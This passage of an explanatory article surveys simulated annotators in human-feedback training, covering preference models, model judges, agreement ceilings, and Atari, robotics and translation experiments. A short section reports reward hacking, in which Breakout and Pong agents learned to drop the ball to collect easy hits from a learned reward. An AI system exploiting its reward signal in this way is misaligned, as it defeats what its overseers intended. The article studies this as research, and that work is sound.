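# Simulated annotators in alignment experiments, and what happened when real people were used

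## What simulated annotators are and how their results can be checked

A simulated annotator is a program that supplies the judgments a person would otherwise give in an experiment. Simulated annotators are used in research on learning from human feedback, in which developers train an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour instead of on a hand-written measure of success. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often use a program instead. The program may be a script that looks up a game score, a formula that compares a translation with a reference, or another language model. Much of what researchers believe about these methods comes from such experiments. Only a human check, which repeats the experiment or its main comparison using human annotators, can show whether the findings hold with real people.

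### Learning from comparisons

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second model, the reward model, on those choices to score any answer. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, by reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

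To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine answers at a time on some 33,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The reinforcement learning step used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The contractors' opinions influenced the policy in that step only through the reward model trained on these rankings, so a program can replace the contractors in the comparisons without any change to the rest of the training process.

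Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a hidden score, and if answer X has score x and answer Y has score y, then

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − y) / T)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and it is 50% when the scores are equal. To fit a reward model, developers adjust it until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

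The temperature, T, sets how much a given difference in score affects the labeler's choice. The labeler nearly always picks the better answer at a temperature near zero, and chooses almost at random at a very high one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a labeler who picks the better answer 90% of the time. Doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%, because the odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1. Many papers use the inverse, β = 1/T, and call it rationality. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) points out that temperature and the scale of the scores can't be estimated separately from choices alone, because doubling both leaves every probability unchanged. Reward models for chat usually omit T, so the scale of the scores includes its effect.

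The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes that human mistakes are common when two answers are close in reward, rare when they are far apart, and not biased in any particular direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that a fixed β treats every departure from the true reward as uniform random noise, when some of it is systematic. A simulated annotator that draws its choices from the formula makes exactly the kind of mistakes that the reward model is designed for, so it may be easier for the method under test to handle than real annotators are.

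### The kinds of simulated annotator

A scripted labeler reads the task's true reward and picks whichever clip of behaviour scores higher. This works in games and simulated robotics, where a reward function already exists. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) added programmed errors to such a script. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) also trains simulated robots with labelers that sometimes flip an answer or give part of a clip too little weight.

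A reference metric scores an output by how closely it matches something a person wrote. BLEU, the best-known one for translation, counts the short word sequences that an output shares with a human translation, and ROUGE does much the same for summaries. An experimenter can use this score in place of a reader's rating, so people take part only by writing the references.

A gold reward model is a fixed reward model that the experimenter treats as the truth and uses to label data for training a second, proxy reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The model scores two answers, converts the scores into a Bradley-Terry probability and uses that probability to draw a simulated choice. The policies being trained are much smaller Gemma models. The paper argues that because the annotator is more complex than the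 policy, the results are more likely to carry over to people, who may also be more complex than the policy. That is plausible, but people can also differ from Gemini in ways other than complexity.

A model judge is a language model prompted to compare, score or choose between outputs. The best-known example is in AlpacaFarm, a 2023 test bed for instruction-following methods. *DxHF* (2025), which proposes a new interface for labelers, uses a language model to rate each text's helpfulness from 0 to 1, then adjusts a parameter, β, to simulate more or less consistent annotators.

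A simulated user plays the human side of a conversation and may also rate it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) had simulators rate an assistant after every turn, then correlated the average rating with the ratings people had given in 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. The correlation was stronger for simulators trained for the purpose than for those that were only prompted.

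The obvious reason to use simulated annotators is money. Lambert puts a single human preference at a dollar or more, and one from a frontier model at less than a cent. Lee and colleagues call real human input prohibitive for anyone who wants to evaluate candidate algorithms quickly. A script also gives different laboratories the same labels. The best scientific reason is that a scripted task has a known true reward, so the experimenter can measure exactly how well the trained agent does. A human contractor's reward function can't be observed directly.

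Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, list three differences between their script's labels and human ones. The script gives an exact total reward, while people find it easier to rank two clips. It also labels everything, while people label only a fraction, and it makes no mistakes. They tested only the effect of mistakes, by adding noise, and left human labels to future work.

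### Four claims that a human check can test

"It works with real people" can mean at least four things:

- Label agreement: the simulated annotator and a person give the same judgment on the same item.
- Method ranking: the simulated experiment places competing methods in the order that people would.
- The shape or direction of an effect: a curve bends, or a difference points, the same way with people as without them.
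- Final quality: people who judge the finished system find it better.

A simulated annotator can pass one of these tests and fail another. The clearest evidence on the first two tests comes from *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), a preregistered study in which five model judges re-judged 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous systems. Label agreement was poor for every judge, with a median Cohen's κ of 0.22 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet two of the five judges ranked the nine systems almost as the voters did, with a Kendall's τ of 0.89 (1 means an identical order). One of those two, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a κ of only 0.27. GPT-6 Luna had a κ of 0.05 and a τ of 0.17, so its ranking had little in common with the voters'. Han and Kim had predicted a median τ above 0.8, but the result was 0.67.

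Poor labels can still give a good ranking when errors in opposite directions cancel. In a small test reported in *Beyond the Surface* (2025), model judges and people disagreed on 26 of 100 comparisons between two Llama models, but the larger model's win rate was 66% according to the judges and 63% according to the people. Errors don't cancel when they consistently favor one of the systems being compared. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) describes a search-engine case in which human labels placed certain reference rankings above every ranker built on a language model, while model judges completely reversed that order.

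*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows the gap between label agreement and final quality. Wu swapped a share of the labels in a preference dataset, trained reward models on the result, and had each one pick the best of up to 64 answers. With 10% of labels swapped, the reward model's accuracy on pairs fell by less than one percentage point. But the average margin between good and bad answers halved with 16% of labels swapped in a small model, and with 33% in a larger one. The improvement in the selected answers shrank as more labels were swapped and was gone at 50%, although the reward model's own scores still rose with every extra candidate. Wu measured answer quality with an uncorrupted reward model, so the experiment doesn't show what people would have thought of the answers.

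### Noise, bias and strategy

Suppose that method A truly wins 55% of comparisons against some baseline, and method B wins 53%. An annotator now flips a quarter of the labels at random. A method's observed wins consist of the true wins that escape flipping plus the losses that flipping turns into wins. With a true win rate p and an error rate e, the observed rate is

p' = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

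In this example, A comes out at 52.5% and B at 51.5%. The gap has halved, but A still ranks above B, as it will for any error rate below one half. Errors like these, which vary at random and tend to cancel over many judgments, are called noise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) covers the general case, where the judge may err more often on wins than on losses.

Noisy labels increase the number of comparisons needed to detect a difference between methods. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each method needs about 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)² comparisons, where a and b are the two observed win rates. Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of labels, so the one-point gap needs about 39,000 comparisons per method, while the original two-point gap would have needed about 9,700. Running both methods on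 the same prompts can reduce these numbers. At Lambert's prices, 78,000 noisy labels from a model (39,000 for each method) still cost less than $800. People who never made a mistake would need to supply only about 19,500 labels, but would charge at least $19,500.

Now suppose that the judge makes no random errors but favours long answers, and that B's answers are long enough to gain three percentage points. A stays at 55% and B rises to 56%, so B ranks above A. This is bias, and more data makes a statistically significant result in favour of the wrong method more likely. With 39,000 comparisons per method, the chance is 80%.

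Han and Kim's judges show both patterns. They were tested on 23 pairs of systems where the human preference was clear. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recovered the direction of that preference on 22 pairs with 25 verdicts per pair, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight of them. Luna failed to recover it on 16 pairs, even with 100 verdicts per pair. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic data the reverse. If that is right, the bias in the cheaper synthetic data is more dangerous than the noise in human data.

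Researchers can correct for a judge's errors if they know its error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates these rates and uses them to estimate the true score from the judge's score. Fiedler objects that the rates may differ between the models being compared. On a set of biology questions, one judge could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones when Gemma 3 had written them, but did considerably better with Qwen 2.5's answers. Applying the same correction to both models produced a confidently negative estimate of the difference between them, when the difference was actually positive.

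Labelers can also introduce error strategically, by giving labels that don't reflect their opinions. For example, they might see that A wins 55% of the time but want the developer to ship B. If they report four of A's wins as losses in every hundred comparisons, A drops to 51% and falls behind B, although nobody's opinion was wrong. Shortcuts, such as picking the longer answer to finish sooner, are also strategic. Unlike a fixed taste for length, strategy changes when the pay or the use of the labels changes, so *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) tries to design rules that make honest reporting serve the labeler's interests. Ordinary simulations leave out strategic behavior because a scripted labeler has no stake in the outcome.

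### Agreement ceilings

A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time may be poor or excellent, depending on how often people agree with each other. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group of labelers on 77.3%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) cites human agreement of 81% for MT-Bench, a set of test conversations, and 66% for Chatbot Arena. *HREF* (2024) found 67% on instruction following. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) rightly reports its judge's agreement with people (86.7%) alongside the ceiling, which is people's agreement with each other (88.9%).

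A model can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose each labeler matches the majority view on 80% of pairs, with independent errors. Two labelers then agree on 68% of pairs (64% where both match the majority and 4% where neither does), while a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with each of them on 80%. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares research ideas, two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time, while a person and a model did so about 64% of the time. Many of the disagreements involved ties.

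Researchers often score a judge against a pooled human label and then compare the result with agreement between individuals, which can easily make the judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) proposes holding out each human rater in turn and scoring that person against the pooled ratings of the others. By this standard, the best judges from three software-engineering studies all scored below people overall. Some judges had seemed to beat people on items where the raters disagreed, but on contested code summaries, a human put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage.

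People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged pairs of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% where the first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been slight. The sample is small, but if the errors in the two sessions were independent, even a perfect model of each person's settled preference would match a given label only about 80% of the time. A program's consistency is no evidence that it is right. Flash-Lite repeated its verdict every time Han and Kim asked again, but its κ with the voters was only 0.30.

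Any ceiling is specific to the group of people it was measured on. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, depending on the quality being rated, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of the crowd's, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did.

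## Games and robot control: labels computed from the true reward

Games and simulated robots come with a reward function, so researchers can train one agent on labels from people and another on labels from a script, then compare the two on the same scale. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this for seven Atari games and eight simulated robotics tasks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The procedure for training chatbots developed from theirs. Later control papers have repeated the comparison with other algorithms and labelers.

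### Learning from short clips

The agent in these experiments has no access to the true reward, and in the Atari games the researchers also blacked out the score on the screen. The policy and the reward model train at the same time. The system takes pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior and sends them to a labeler, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". It discards the "can't tell" answers and uses the rest to update the reward model. Labeling continues throughout training, so people can mark down any way the agent finds to exploit the reward model.

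A clip's score is the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to each moment in it. Christiano and colleagues corrected the Bradley-Terry formula by assuming that a labeler answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the comparison. Half of those random answers will be right by luck, so the correction allows for a 5% error rate on the easiest pairs.

The scripted labeler, called a synthetic oracle in the paper, compares the total true reward of the two clips and declares a tie if the totals are equal. Most of the human labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They took three to five seconds per comparison and played each Atari game for five minutes before labeling it. Each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

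On the robotics tasks, 700 human labels worked about as well for training as between 350 and 700 scripted ones. The exception was Ant, a walking robot, where human labels worked much better than scripted ones. The instructions told the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and to use speed only as a tiebreaker. The true reward also included a simple hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful for training than the contractors' preference for upright clips.

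On Atari, agents trained on 5,500 human labels usually did about as well as agents trained on the same number of scripted labels, or slightly worse. Often they only matched agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels (3,300). Christiano and colleagues suggest three causes for the gap: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and uneven working hours, which concentrated the labels on a narrow range of situations. The last is unrelated to human judgment, and better scheduling might fix it. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

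Human labels worked best in Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anything, so it can learn little from the game score or the scripted labels. The contractors also rewarded any progress towards passing a car, a technique called reward shaping, and the agent they trained beat the one trained directly on the game score.

Each human result in these comparisons comes from a single run, while the scripted results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for Atari. One author labeled two of the robotics tasks because time was short. The researchers tested the method's design using only scripted labels. When they collected all the labels at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, but nobody checked whether this also happens with human labels.

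### Shaping that went wrong

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine games with a different learning algorithm, DQN. Their results suggest that human labels had done better in Enduro mostly because they made up for the old algorithm's poor exploration. With scripted labels alone, DQN scored 1,600 in Enduro, where the 2017 method had scored 0, and human labels no longer beat scripted ones.

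In the runs with people, the agent first imitated recordings of an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 clip comparisons. Human and scripted labels worked about equally well in most games, but human labels did clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Human labels did better only in Beamrider, a shooting game, probably because of reward shaping.

A human-trained agent can score badly for four reasons. The reward model may fail to fit the labels, the agent may fail to maximize the learned reward, the labelers may make mistakes, or they may want something other than a high score. The first two problems can also occur with a script, so Ibarz and colleagues looked to the other two to explain the gap. They made the script mislabel pairs at various rates to measure the effect of mistakes. Their human labelers had erred on 5% to 10% of pairs. Errors at that rate had little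 effect in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that most pairs of clips contain none. With so few informative labels, each wrong one presumably matters more.

Mistakes therefore don't explain much of the failure in Breakout and Pong, both of which involve hitting a ball with a paddle. The labelers prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, which seems sensible because an agent can't score without hitting the ball. But the agent learned that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile, because the restart offered an easy hit.

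As a made-up example, suppose the reward model has learned that a hit is worth 1 and a lost ball is worth -0.5. An agent that keeps a rally going and hits the ball every three seconds earns about 0.33 per second. If it can lose the ball, wait for the restart and make an easy hit all within one second, it earns 0.5 per second. Each label used to train this reward model could be reasonable, because a clip with a hit usually is better than a clip without one. More labels of the same kind wouldn't help, since the error is a bias.

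In Montezuma's Revenge, the labelers marked down clips in which the character died, which the game score doesn't penalize, and the agent became passive. Labelers also favored clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. These hints produced "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior, although Ibarz and colleagues had expected them to help in games that need a lot of exploration. Expert demonstrations were a better way for people to guide exploration.

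Not every difference between people and the script mattered. In Q\*bert, where the player changes the color of tiles, the reward model trained on human labels could not distinguish between covering one tile and covering two in a short clip, but the model trained on the script's labels could. Over 1,000 steps of play, both models tracked the true score well. The comparison of reward models was also somewhat unfair to people, because Ibarz and colleagues picked the most successful of their scripted runs but had only one human run per game.

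### B-Pref: a script with human errors

A perfect script is clearly unrealistic, and B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark from Lee and colleagues, was an attempt to do better without paying for human labels. Its simulated labeler takes two clips, i and j, each H steps long, and works through the following steps:

1. **Skip.** Add up the true reward in each clip. If both totals are below a threshold, discard the pair, as a person might if neither clip showed anything worth rewarding.
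2. **Tie.** If the totals differ by less than a second threshold, call the clips equally good.
3. **Choose.** Otherwise, draw a preference at random, using the formula below.
4. **Make a mistake.** Flip the answer with probability ε.

The probability of choosing clip i in the third step is

P(i preferred to j) = exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r_t(i)) / [exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r_t(i)) + exp(β Σ γ^(H−t) r_t(j))],

where r_t is the true reward at step t and each sum runs over the whole clip. This is the Bradley-Terry model with rationality β, plus a discount factor, γ, which makes the labeler short-sighted: at γ = 1 every step counts equally, while at γ = 0.9 a step 20 steps before the end of the clip has only about 12% of the weight of the last one.

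Lee and colleagues started from a perfect script, added one imperfection at a time, and tested two learning algorithms on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms did fairly well when the labels were correct, but often did poorly when the labeler chose with β = 1 or made mistakes with ε = 0.1. This weakness is realistic, because an ε of 0.1 is at the top of the 5% to 10% range that Ibarz and colleagues had observed in people. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, scripts that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the perfect script, which had to choose a winner however close the two clips were.

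Every error in B-Pref is a distortion of the task's own reward. None of its settings, even combined as Lee and colleagues suggest for more complex labelers, can produce someone who dislikes deaths that the score ignores or rewards the agent for approaching a car it hasn't yet passed. The benchmark therefore includes the random mistakes that mattered little in most games, but not the shaping and differences in goals that did the most damage in Breakout and Pong. It also omits disagreement between labelers, changes in one person's standards over a session, and people who judge a clip by how far it falls short of the best possible play (the regret model of human choice).

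### Method rankings with both kinds of label

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested whether scripts and people favor the same methods. Standard reward models score each moment of a clip separately and add up the scores with equal weights. The Preference Transformer takes earlier events into account and gives some moments more weight than others. The researchers compared it with a standard model and with a recurrent network, which also remembers earlier events but weighs all moments equally. They labeled 100 to 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves, then trained policies with IQL, an offline algorithm that learns only from recorded behavior.

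The table shows results averaged over eight runs. Manipulation scores are success rates. The other scores are on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Tasks | Labels | Standard model | Recurrent network | Preference Transformer | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation (AntMaze) | Script | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | |
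| Locomotion | Script | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | |
| Manipulation | Script | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 | 78.6 |
| | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | |

Both older models did worse with human labels in all three groups of tasks. On locomotion, the standard model scored nearly as well as the Preference Transformer with scripted labels, but 21 points lower with human labels. The best method on locomotion also changed, from the recurrent network with scripted labels to the Preference Transformer with human ones. That change is weak evidence because it depends on a single dataset of a hopping robot. The Preference Transformer averaged 39 on that dataset with scripted labels and 69 with human ones, with a standard deviation of about 30 in both cases. Without that dataset, the Preference Transformer leads with either kind of label.

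Kim and colleagues also compared the labels themselves and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one pair of AntMaze clips, the human considered which way the ant-like robot was heading, and the script did not. In another, the script chose the clip in which the robot was closer to the goal but had flipped over, and the human chose the one in which it was still upright. Some of this disagreement was deliberate, because the labeling instructions for AntMaze gave lower priority to a robot that was falling or moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other one. The people and the script applied different criteria, so the disagreement rate doesn't measure human error.

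The AntMaze scores are less reliable than the other examples. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, point out a bug in this benchmark. The recorded data are based on a new random goal in every episode, but the test environment always uses the same one. When they fixed the bug, IQL's score on one maze fell from 62 to 1.5, even with the true reward. They left AntMaze out of their main results.

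Their own method, DPPO, has no reward model. It trains the policy to act more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. With human labels on six locomotion datasets, DPPO averaged 78.8, while the Preference Transformer averaged 67.8 with IQL and 62.2 with CQL, another offline algorithm. With scripted labels, DPPO and the IQL combination did about as well as they had with human labels, but the CQL combination did much worse. The ranking of the three methods stayed the same. The drop with CQL is hard to explain if human labels are just scripted labels plus noise, because the scripted labels had no errors.

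### Labels from a crowd

In both of these studies, the researchers did at least some of the labeling themselves, and they knew what the robots were supposed to do. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Uni-RLHF*, instead hired about 100 crowdworkers with no background in robotics or reinforcement learning. They showed each worker five examples with an expert's analysis, and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold on a small set of expert-labeled pairs. In a test on one driving task, the remaining labels matched the experts' labels 98% of the time. The results therefore apply to trained workers whose labels were filtered, and labels collected without these steps might do worse.

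On nine locomotion datasets, the source of the labels made almost no difference to IQL, which averaged 73.7 with scripted labels and 73.3 with crowd labels when using a standard reward model. But with a third offline algorithm, TD3BC, the source of the labels reversed the ranking of the reward models. The standard model beat a transformer by 74.8 to 63.3 on scripted labels but lost by 71.8 to 51.9 on crowd labels. Choosing a reward model by its results on scripted labels would have picked the wrong one for crowd labels with TD3BC, but the right one with IQL and CQL. These are averages of only three runs per dataset.

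The Atari results are more favorable to people. Yuan and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five games and again trained three agents per condition:

| Game | Scripted labels | Crowd labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3.0 | 33.5 | 79.9 |
| Q\*bert | 8,171 | 11,302 | 11,013 |
| Boxing | 62.4 | 64.5 | 78.2 |
| Enduro | 189.5 | 191.5 | 196.9 |
| Pong | 18.5 | 18.6 | 14.5 |

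The differences in Boxing, Enduro and Pong are much smaller than the variation between runs, although Yuan and colleagues describe the results as a consistent win for crowd labels. Crowd labels clearly did better only in Breakout, where the standard deviations were 1.0 for the script and 10.8 for the crowd. Even there, the crowd-trained agents scored less than half as much as those trained on the true reward.

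The Breakout result is the opposite of what Ibarz and colleagues found, most likely because their agent kept playing the game during training and could discover that dropping the ball led to easy hits. The 2024 agents learned offline with a version of CQL, which discourages actions missing from the recordings. A preference for hitting the ball may be dangerous for an agent free to explore but helpful for one that can only choose among recorded ways of playing. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

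Crowd labels also did well in simulated driving, where a good reward function is hard to write. Agents trained on the researchers' reward, which combined eight factors, succeeded in 70% of attempts on average across three scenarios. Agents trained on crowd labels succeeded in 71%, and those trained on scripted labels in 63%. Most of the difference between crowd and scripted labels came from left turns, where agents succeeded in 70% of attempts with crowd labels and 52% with scripted ones.

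Studies using the same dataset have disagreed about whether human or scripted labels work better. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used scripted labels for every simulated task except one, a set of recordings of a partly trained hopping robot. For that task they used human labels from Kim and colleagues, because even large numbers of scripted labels had been ineffective. But in Kim and colleagues' own tests on these recordings, scripted labels did better than human ones with all three reward models. Yuan and colleagues, who also used these recordings with IQL, found that crowd labels did better than scripted ones with a standard reward model (87.1 against 70.1) but far worse with a transformer (22.7 against 64.4). Which labels work better evidently depends on the reward model and the rest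 of the training setup, as well as on the task.

Luu and colleagues' method, VOTP, starts from about ten labeled pairs and uses a pretrained video model to infer labels for thousands of similar pairs. Its average locomotion score of 92.8 combines three datasets with scripted labels and one with human labels. They also tested it with human labels on a real robot arm. The arm lifted a toy banana in eight of ten attempts and opened a drawer in seven of ten, compared with five of ten on each task after the same training without the inferred labels. The better method in simulation was also better on the real robot, but ten attempts per task are too few to say by how much.

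### Are scripted labels an upper bound?

Human labels have produced higher-scoring agents than labels from a script that reads the true reward in Ant, Enduro, Beamrider and offline Breakout, by each task's own measure of success. Nobody can agree with the true reward more often than the script does, so its agent would set the upper limit if researchers had unlimited labels and a perfect learning algorithm. In practice they have a few thousand labels and an algorithm that may explore badly, so an agent trained on human labels can score higher.

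Scripted labels can carry too little information because a short clip often contains no reward. If one clip in twenty includes a point, about 90% of random pairs contain no points (0.95 × 0.95), and the script labels them ties. A person watching the same pairs can often see that one agent is closer to scoring. Scripted labels can also reflect distinctions too fine to be useful. Ibarz and colleagues found that in Enduro, where points accumulate continuously, the script often marked one of two almost identical clips as better because they differed by a single point. The reward model couldn't learn these preferences, although it did learn the important events, such as crashes.

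In other ways the script makes the problem too easy. Its labels arrive on schedule, without the confusion over clips or the differences in standards that occur with human labelers. Most importantly, the labels come from the same reward that researchers later use to evaluate the agent. If the script is perfect, the labeler can't cause the problem that ruined Breakout and Pong for the human-trained agents in 2018. Scripted results can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well an agent would do with human labels. People tend to help most when the reward is rare or badly designed, and to go wrong most when the agent is free to exploit their shaping.

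### When people want something else

The scores in these comparisons measure how well an agent performs according to the task's reward, which may not reflect what the labelers wanted. Christiano and colleagues also trained an Enduro agent to drive alongside the other cars without passing them. After about 1,300 labels, it stayed level with them for much of the time. This is bad driving by the normal rules of Enduro, so a benchmark that used the game score would count it as a failure of human feedback, even though the agent was doing what the labelers wanted.

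Researchers can reduce this problem by removing parts of the reward that labelers can't judge. Christiano and colleagues, for example, removed the penalty for large torques from the standard robotics tasks because torque is invisible in a video. The solution for Montezuma's Revenge is less clear. The labelers disliked deaths, so a more cautious agent was partly what they had asked for, though they presumably didn't want one that hardly explored. A low game score could mean that the labelers had different goals from the game's or that they failed to teach the agent what they wanted, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

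Some goals have no score to use. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour, and could evaluate the result only by watching it. A script could have supplied those labels only if somebody had first written a reward function for backflips.

Kim and colleagues also judged the finished agents themselves. They watched pairs of anonymous AntMaze runs from agents trained with different reward models, and preferred the agents trained with the Preference Transformer to those trained with either older model. But they had also supplied the training labels, and no one else judged the runs, so the test can't show whether other people would have preferred the same agents.

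## Machine translation: ratings computed from reference translations

Translation has no built-in score like a game's, so a simulated annotator needs another measure of quality. In the 2010s researchers usually used BLEU, which scores a translation by its similarity to a reference translation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) distorted BLEU scores to resemble human ratings and found that their system could still learn from them. A year later, a related method learned nothing from real star ratings on eBay. A second study, with recruited bilingual raters, had more success.

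### BLEU as a user's rating

Developers normally use BLEU to compare whole systems over thousands of sentences, but researchers simulating a user apply it to one sentence at a time. For sequences of one, two, three and four words, BLEU calculates the share of those in the output that also appear in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, reduced if the output is shorter than the reference. A single sentence often has no four-word sequence in common with its reference, which would make the score zero, so Nguyen and colleagues used a smoothed version that adds one to the counts for the longer sequences.

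As a made-up example, suppose the reference is "The storm hit the capital last night" and the system writes "The storm struck the capital last night". Six of the seven words match, as do four of six pairs, two of five triples and one of four quadruples. After smoothing, the score is

(6/7 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.59.

A score of 0.59 is low for a good translation. "The storm missed the capital last night" receives the same score, although it gets the main fact wrong.

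A developer who has reference translations can train on them directly, so learning from BLEU scores is mainly interesting as a simulation of cases where users rate translations but nobody has written references. Facebook and eBay, for example, asked users to rate translations from one to five stars. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler sees only the payout of the machine he plays. The system receives a score for the one translation it shows, but no information about what a correct translation would be or how any other translation would have scored. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible 20-word outputs.

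Nguyen and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a second network that predicted each translation's score. Training made the words in a translation more likely if its actual score was higher than predicted, and less likely if it was lower.

### Three distortions modeled on human raters

Earlier work had given the system plain BLEU scores, which Nguyen and colleagues considered highly unrealistic. They kept BLEU as the true quality, s, but gave the system only a distorted score, s'. They tried three distortions, one at a time.

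The first was rounding, since people give stars or thumbs instead of decimals:

s' = round(g × s) / g.

With g = 5 there are six possible ratings, and with g = 1 there are only two.

The second was random variation between raters:

s' ~ Normal(s, λσ(s)²).

To find a realistic σ, Nguyen and colleagues used 7,200 translations that several workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, had each rated. They treated the average rating as the truth and measured how far individual ratings strayed from it. On a scale from 0 to 100, two straight lines described the standard deviation:

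σ(s) = 0.64s − 0.02 if s is below 50, and 67 − 0.67s otherwise.

Raters largely agreed about terrible and excellent translations. For translations in the middle, the standard deviation was above 30, so one with an average rating of 50 could easily get a 20 or an 80. The parameter λ scales the variance, and λ = 1 matches the human data.

The third distortion was skew, for raters who are consistently harsh or generous:

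s' = s^ρ.

A harsh rater with ρ = 2 turns a score of 0.3 into 0.09, while a generous one with ρ = 0.5 turns it into 0.55.

Nguyen and colleagues trained systems to translate TED talks into English from German and Chinese, first on about 190,000 sentence pairs and then on about 165,000 simulated ratings. Without distortion, the ratings raised average sentence BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) by 2.8 points for German and 1.1 for Chinese. Variance at the human level cut these gains by about 30%, but variance a fifth as large did no harm. Rounding the ratings to six or more levels made no difference, and even with two levels the systems gained at least a point. Most kinds of skew reduced the gain by no more than 10%. The exception was a very harsh rater (ρ = 4), who reduced it by as much as 35% by turning a rating of 0.3 into 0.008, which leaves the system little to learn from.

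The paper's introduction describes the results under realistic noise as not significantly worse than those without noise, which is hard to reconcile with losing 30% of the gain. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) cites the same experiments to illustrate how badly translation systems handle human-level noise. That seems too pessimistic, because a system that keeps 70% of its gain is still learning. A developer who believed the simulation would expect to need more ratings from real users, but would not expect the method to fail.

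Naradowsky, Zhang and Duh (2020), in *Machine Translation System Selection from Bandit Feedback*, used the same three distortions in choosing which of eight translation systems to use for each sentence. They found that the type of feedback had little overall effect. Their problem was easier in one respect, because the systems could differ so much in quality that even crude ratings would soon identify the good ones. On patents, for example, the eight systems' BLEU scores ranged from 8 to 62. This study didn't use human raters either.

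### Star ratings on eBay

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) was the first test with real users. It used ratings that eBay had collected on its Spanish site, where shoppers who hovered over a machine-translated product title could see the English original and rate the translation on a five-star scale. The dataset contained about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Most titles had a single rating, and half had an average of five stars.

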